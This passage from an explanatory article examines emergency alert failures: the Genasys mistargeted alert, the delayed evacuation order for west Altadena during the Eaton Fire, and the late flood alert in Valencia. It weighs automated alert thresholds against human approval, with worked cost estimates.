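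Genasys described the episode as "a breakdown in alert targeting" in a complex environment, and complained that nobody had covered how much its software had sped up evacuation notices. Both points can be true. Before the county had zone maps, its staff drew each area by hand and moved files between systems, which was slow and also caused errors.

Checks on alerting software are weaker than checks on the people who use it. Five years after Congress ordered improvements to IPAWS, FEMA had not fully set up its certification programmes for users and software companies, according to Garcia's office. The county's main review of its fire alerts did not mention the 9 January mistake, according to Audacy's *L.A. County report on fire alerting ignores major glitch during emergency*.

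### Why west Altadena's order came at 3:25 a.m.

The day before the false alert, a late alert did far more harm. The Eaton Fire started in the mountains above Altadena, a town that Lake Avenue divides into east and west. HeySoCal's *Investigation finds no fault in Eaton Fire evacuation decisions* (2026) reports that the fire killed 19 people and destroyed more than 9,400 structures. All but one of the deaths were west of Lake Avenue, according to LAist's *New report on Eaton Fire evacuation alerts finds ‘no failure’ by officials*.

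Most of the times below come from Citygate Associates' *Investigation Report of the Eaton Fire Evacuation Alerts* (2026).

| Time, 7–8 January | Event |
|---|---|
| 6:15 p.m. | The fire starts in Eaton Canyon |
| 6:45 p.m. | High winds ground all firefighting aircraft |
| 7:26 p.m. | First evacuation orders, including Altadena zones east of Lake Avenue |
| 9:08–9:52 p.m. | Fire moves west across the mountain slopes, out of the commanders' sight |
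| 11:49 p.m. | A battalion chief reports a structure fire west of Lake Avenue |
| 12:55 a.m. | A sheriff's deputy reports a house on fire west of Lake Avenue |
| 2:18 a.m. | Firefighters report by radio that the fire is moving west |
| 3:25 a.m. | First evacuation orders west of Lake Avenue, for 13 zones |
| 5:13 a.m. | The main fire front is one block west of Lake Avenue |

The National Weather Service forecast the windstorm well. It first warned of the storm a week ahead, and on 6 January it declared a "Particularly Dangerous Situation", a label it rarely uses. The fire department roughly doubled the number of people available by keeping a whole shift on duty past its normal hours. But the commanders did not know where the fire was going.

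Fire agencies have software that predicts how a fire will spread from the weather, the slope and the vegetation. Citygate says it would not have helped, because it works only for fires in vegetation, not for fires that spread from house to house, and because an analyst has to correct it regularly with observations of the real fire. Those observations normally come from aircraft, and even the state's observation plane could not fly.

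FireGuard, a National Guard programme, maps a fire's hottest edge every 15 to 45 minutes from thermal satellite images. Its maps show the fire spreading west above Altadena before 10 p.m., more than five hours before the evacuation order. Citygate used these maps for its investigation, but the commanders did not have them that night. The Los Angeles County Fire Department has since adopted FireGuard and is testing another satellite service, according to its *County of Los Angeles Fire Department Releases Independent Investigation Findings* (2026).

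Without a map, the commanders relied partly on experience. A 1993 fire in the same mountains had spread east, and firefighters had stopped it before it got far into the towns. The Eaton Fire also spread east at first, so they treated the area up to Lake Avenue as a generous buffer. But firefighters had done most of the work of stopping the 1993 fire in daylight, with aircraft.

Some residents drew the same conclusion about the fire's direction. The phrase "The fire is moving east" spread on social media and made people west of Lake Avenue less inclined to leave, according to Los Angeles County's published synopsis of its main review. The lack of an official warning for their side of the avenue must have made the phrase more convincing.

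### Who could decide

OEM staff could send an alert within minutes, but fire and sheriff's commanders decided whether to send one. Nobody told OEM to alert west Altadena until about 3 a.m. The Los Angeles Times' *Emergency management officials not to blame for west Altadena alert failures* (2025) reported this from unnamed sources, and later reviews support it. OEM received no instructions to send any alert for the Eaton Fire between 1:12 and 3:00 a.m.

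McChrystal Group's *After Action Review of Alerts and Evacuations* (2025), which the county's supervisors commissioned, found that county policies on who could order an evacuation were unclear and contradictory. It also found that OEM was too small for its job, with 37 full-time staff for a county of ten million people. The review concluded there was "no single point of failure".

The people who could approve evacuations were busy with other emergencies. The first fire department commander left at 10:30 p.m. to run another fire. Around midnight, a security supervisor from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory warned the new command team that a fire in certain buildings there would be catastrophic, and dealing with this occupied the team for about two hours. Between 1 and 2 a.m., crews were dealing with about 30 building fires, and the operations chief was receiving a new request for help every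 two minutes on average. Human approval depends on somebody having time to consider people who have not yet called for help, and nobody had that job. Citygate recommends giving it to a specialist with no other duties at the start of any very dangerous fire, and the fire department supports the idea.

The order came 67 minutes after the radio report at 2:18. The commanders spent about 42 of those minutes assessing the threat, choosing zones and briefing the OEM representative. Staff at the operations centre took another 25 minutes to send the alert. Later orders followed more quickly, covering 23 more zones at 4:35 and 19 at 5:15, according to Los Angeles County's *Timeline Overview of Eaton Fire*.

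### A disputed phone call

The commanders may have had an earlier chance to order the evacuation, before midnight. Fire department staff in the field recalled suggesting evacuation orders for the Altadena foothills, as far west as La Cañada, but the commanders did not remember this. If the suggestion was made, acting on it at once would have given west Altadena its order almost four hours earlier.

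Citygate found text messages, sent just after a six-minute call at 11:24 p.m., that asked for two zones in Sierra Madre, on the eastern side of the fire. It argues that the call was also about the east, because the caller would have followed up if there had been a misunderstanding. McChrystal Group wrote in an amendment to its *After-Action Review of Alert Notification Systems and Evacuation Policies* (2026) that the texts "do not confirm" a discussion of Altadena, but it kept the field staff's recollection of one. McChrystal Group's reading seems fairer, because the texts show only which two zones somebody typed after the call, and a six-minute conversation can cover more than that.

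### Was there a delay?

Citygate concludes that there was "no failure" to request the orders sooner, and stresses that they went out before the main fire front crossed Lake Avenue. But the front is a poor measure of danger in a windstorm, because embers and falling power lines start fires well ahead of it. The deputy reported a burning house west of the avenue at 12:55 a.m., two and a half hours before the order. It is the first one there that later damage records confirm. Citygate attributes many of the fires before midnight to power lines, but in winds that strong a burning house threatens its neighbours however the fire started.

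The investigation's detailed timeline is valuable, but its verdict deserves more caution because the fire department asked for an investigation of its own decisions and the county's lawyers hired the firm. Other accounts are less favourable. Toohey, Castleman and Fry (2025), in *Officials knew west Altadena at risk hours earlier*, report that a state-commissioned timeline showed the fire heading for west Altadena earlier than people had believed. Tom Cova, who studies wildfire evacuations, told FireRescue1 that the extreme conditions did not excuse unclear policies or poor training. He thought the McChrystal review had not answered the biggest question of what caused the delay.

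Zaire Calvin, whose sister died in the fire, told LAist that Citygate's report felt like another "slap in the face". California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is investigating whether unlawful discrimination by race, disability or age contributed to the late alert, according to the Associated Press's *California announces investigation into delayed evacuation orders during LA-area wildfire*. Citygate found no sign of such discrimination. The governor's office and the state auditor are also reviewing the fires, according to Los Angeles County's *Eaton & Palisades Fires After-Action Reviews and Reports*.

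### Valencia, 29 October 2024

Officials in Valencia, in eastern Spain, had a good forecast and a river gauge that worked until early evening. About 230 people died. Many lived in towns where little rain had fallen, along the Rambla del Poyo, a normally dry ravine that carried the water down from the hills.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Shortly after 7:30 a.m. | AEMET, the weather service, issues a red warning for heavy rain, its highest level |
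| Around midday | The ravine carries 264 cubic metres of water a second, and the region warns towns along it |
| 4:13 p.m. | The river authority reports that the flow has fallen to about 29 |
| 5:00 p.m. | The region's emergency committee meets |
| 6:43 p.m. | The river authority emails that the flow has reached 1,686 |
| 6:55 p.m. | The gauge records 2,282, its last reading before the flood destroys it |
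| 8:11 p.m. | The regional government sends an alert to phones across the province |

The alert went out more than 12 hours after the red warning and 88 minutes after the 6:43 email. By then, its instructions mattered almost as much as its timing. It told people to avoid travelling in the province, but it did not tell them to go upstairs or to stay out of underground garages, where people died trying to move their cars.

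Spain's regions are responsible for this kind of alert. The regional government blamed the river authority, a central government body, for sending no email about the ravine between 4:13 and 6:43 p.m. The river authority replied that its gauge readings were online throughout. Both explanations are partly convincing. Officials with several rivers to follow naturally rely on the messages they receive, but they should have checked the public readings without waiting for an email. The University of Valencia had cancelled classes because of the forecast alone.

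A judge in Catarroja, one of the flooded towns, opened a criminal investigation. In March 2025 she named the region's former interior minister and the minister's former deputy for emergencies as suspects. Both deny wrongdoing. The judge wrote that the alert was late and its content mistaken. She has declined to pursue the heads of the weather service and the river authority, reasoning that alerting the public was the region's job. Her conclusions are provisional, and only a trial can establish guilt.

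The parliamentary inquiries are weaker evidence. Conservatives ran the region and Socialists ran the central government, so each side gained from blaming the other's agency. Carlos Mazón, the region's president, was at a long lunch that afternoon and reached the emergency centre after the alert went out. He announced his resignation in November 2025. When an inquiry in the Spanish Congress questioned him later that month, he again blamed a lack of information from the central government's agencies.

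### Would a threshold have done better?

To avoid delays like these, software could send the alert as soon as a forecast passes a threshold. How much this would have helped depends on which measurement triggers the alert.

In Valencia, an automatic alert triggered by the red rain warning would have given people more than 12 hours' notice. But it would have sent the same message to everyone in the warning area, including many people who would not be flooded, and would do so again with every future red warning. It also could not have explained why people in the dry towns downstream were in danger. "Stay away from ravines and be ready to go upstairs" would have been a reasonable automatic message that morning, because people could follow it with very little disruption.

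A trigger based on the ravine gauge would have been more precise, though not simple. With a threshold of 250 cubic metres a second, it would have sent an alert around midday, when the flow reached 264. By 4:13 p.m. the flow was down to about 29, and software that sent an all-clear then would have reassured people just before the worst of the flood. The flow passed 250 again before 6:43, so a second alert would have reached phones at least 88 minutes before the real one. The software would also have needed a rule for when the gauge stopped reporting, since its last reading came over an hour before the real alert.

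Of the cases here, Valencia is the strongest argument for automation. The information and the software to send the alert were available and the committee was already meeting, so the human part of the process caused most of the last 88 minutes of delay.

Automation would have helped less in Altadena, at least with the information available that night. A trigger based on the weather forecast would have sent evacuation alerts to millions of people across southern California before any fire had started. A trigger based on a spread model would have had no observations to use. One based on satellite maps might have alerted west Altadena by about 10 p.m., but only if somebody had connected FireGuard to the alert system and decided in advance how close a fire had to be to set off an alert. Some of these alerts would be false, because a fire can approach a town and then turn away.

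Under a simpler rule that needs no forecast, the software could warn neighboring zones to get ready whenever a zone gets an evacuation order. This was not county policy in January 2025, although commanders did it in some cases. The rule would have warned people just west of Lake Avenue by 9 p.m., when the zones directly east of it got an order, almost six and a half hours before their real alert. It would also have sent extra warnings to places that never burned. McChrystal Group counted 58 evacuation warnings and 100 orders during the Eaton Fire, and this rule would have added more warnings all around the fire's edge. But people who get a warning only have to pack and stay alert, which is much less harmful than being asleep when a fire arrives.

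The decision to send an alert on 9 January was right, but the software then lost the target area and the alert went to the whole county. No threshold would have prevented this. An automatic system with the same fault would also have alerted the whole county, and the mistake might have gone unnoticed for longer than 2 minutes and 47 seconds.

### When approval is worth the wait

The cost of a delay can go into the same sum as the cost of a false alarm. Suppose, as in the earlier flood example, that 85% of the alerts a system drafts are false, that a precaution costs 1 unit and that a timely alert avoids a loss of 20. A reviewer who blocks half of the false alerts, and none of the true ones, saves

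0.85 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.425

units per alert on average. If waiting for the reviewer loses a fifth of the benefit of each true alert, the delay costs

0.15 × 0.2 × 20 = 0.6

units, so the public would be better off without the review. The two sides balance when the delay loses about 14% of the benefit. Review is easy to justify for a heat alert that goes out a day ahead, because half an hour makes no difference. It is hard to justify when water is already coming down a ravine, unless the reviewer can decide in a minute or two.

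The calculation is different for an evacuation order, because evacuation costs far more than 1 unit and can itself kill people. A city could therefore let software send less disruptive messages, such as a warning to a neighbouring zone or advice to go upstairs, and keep a person in charge of evacuation orders. That person should have no other job during the emergency and should have access to the same satellite maps and gauge readings that the software uses.

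Agencies could also practise the slow steps that come before sending an alert. Drills and monthly tests show that staff can send a message, but in Altadena sending took only about 25 of the last 67 minutes. A better drill would measure the time from a radio report of fire in an unexpected place until a phone in the right zone sounds.
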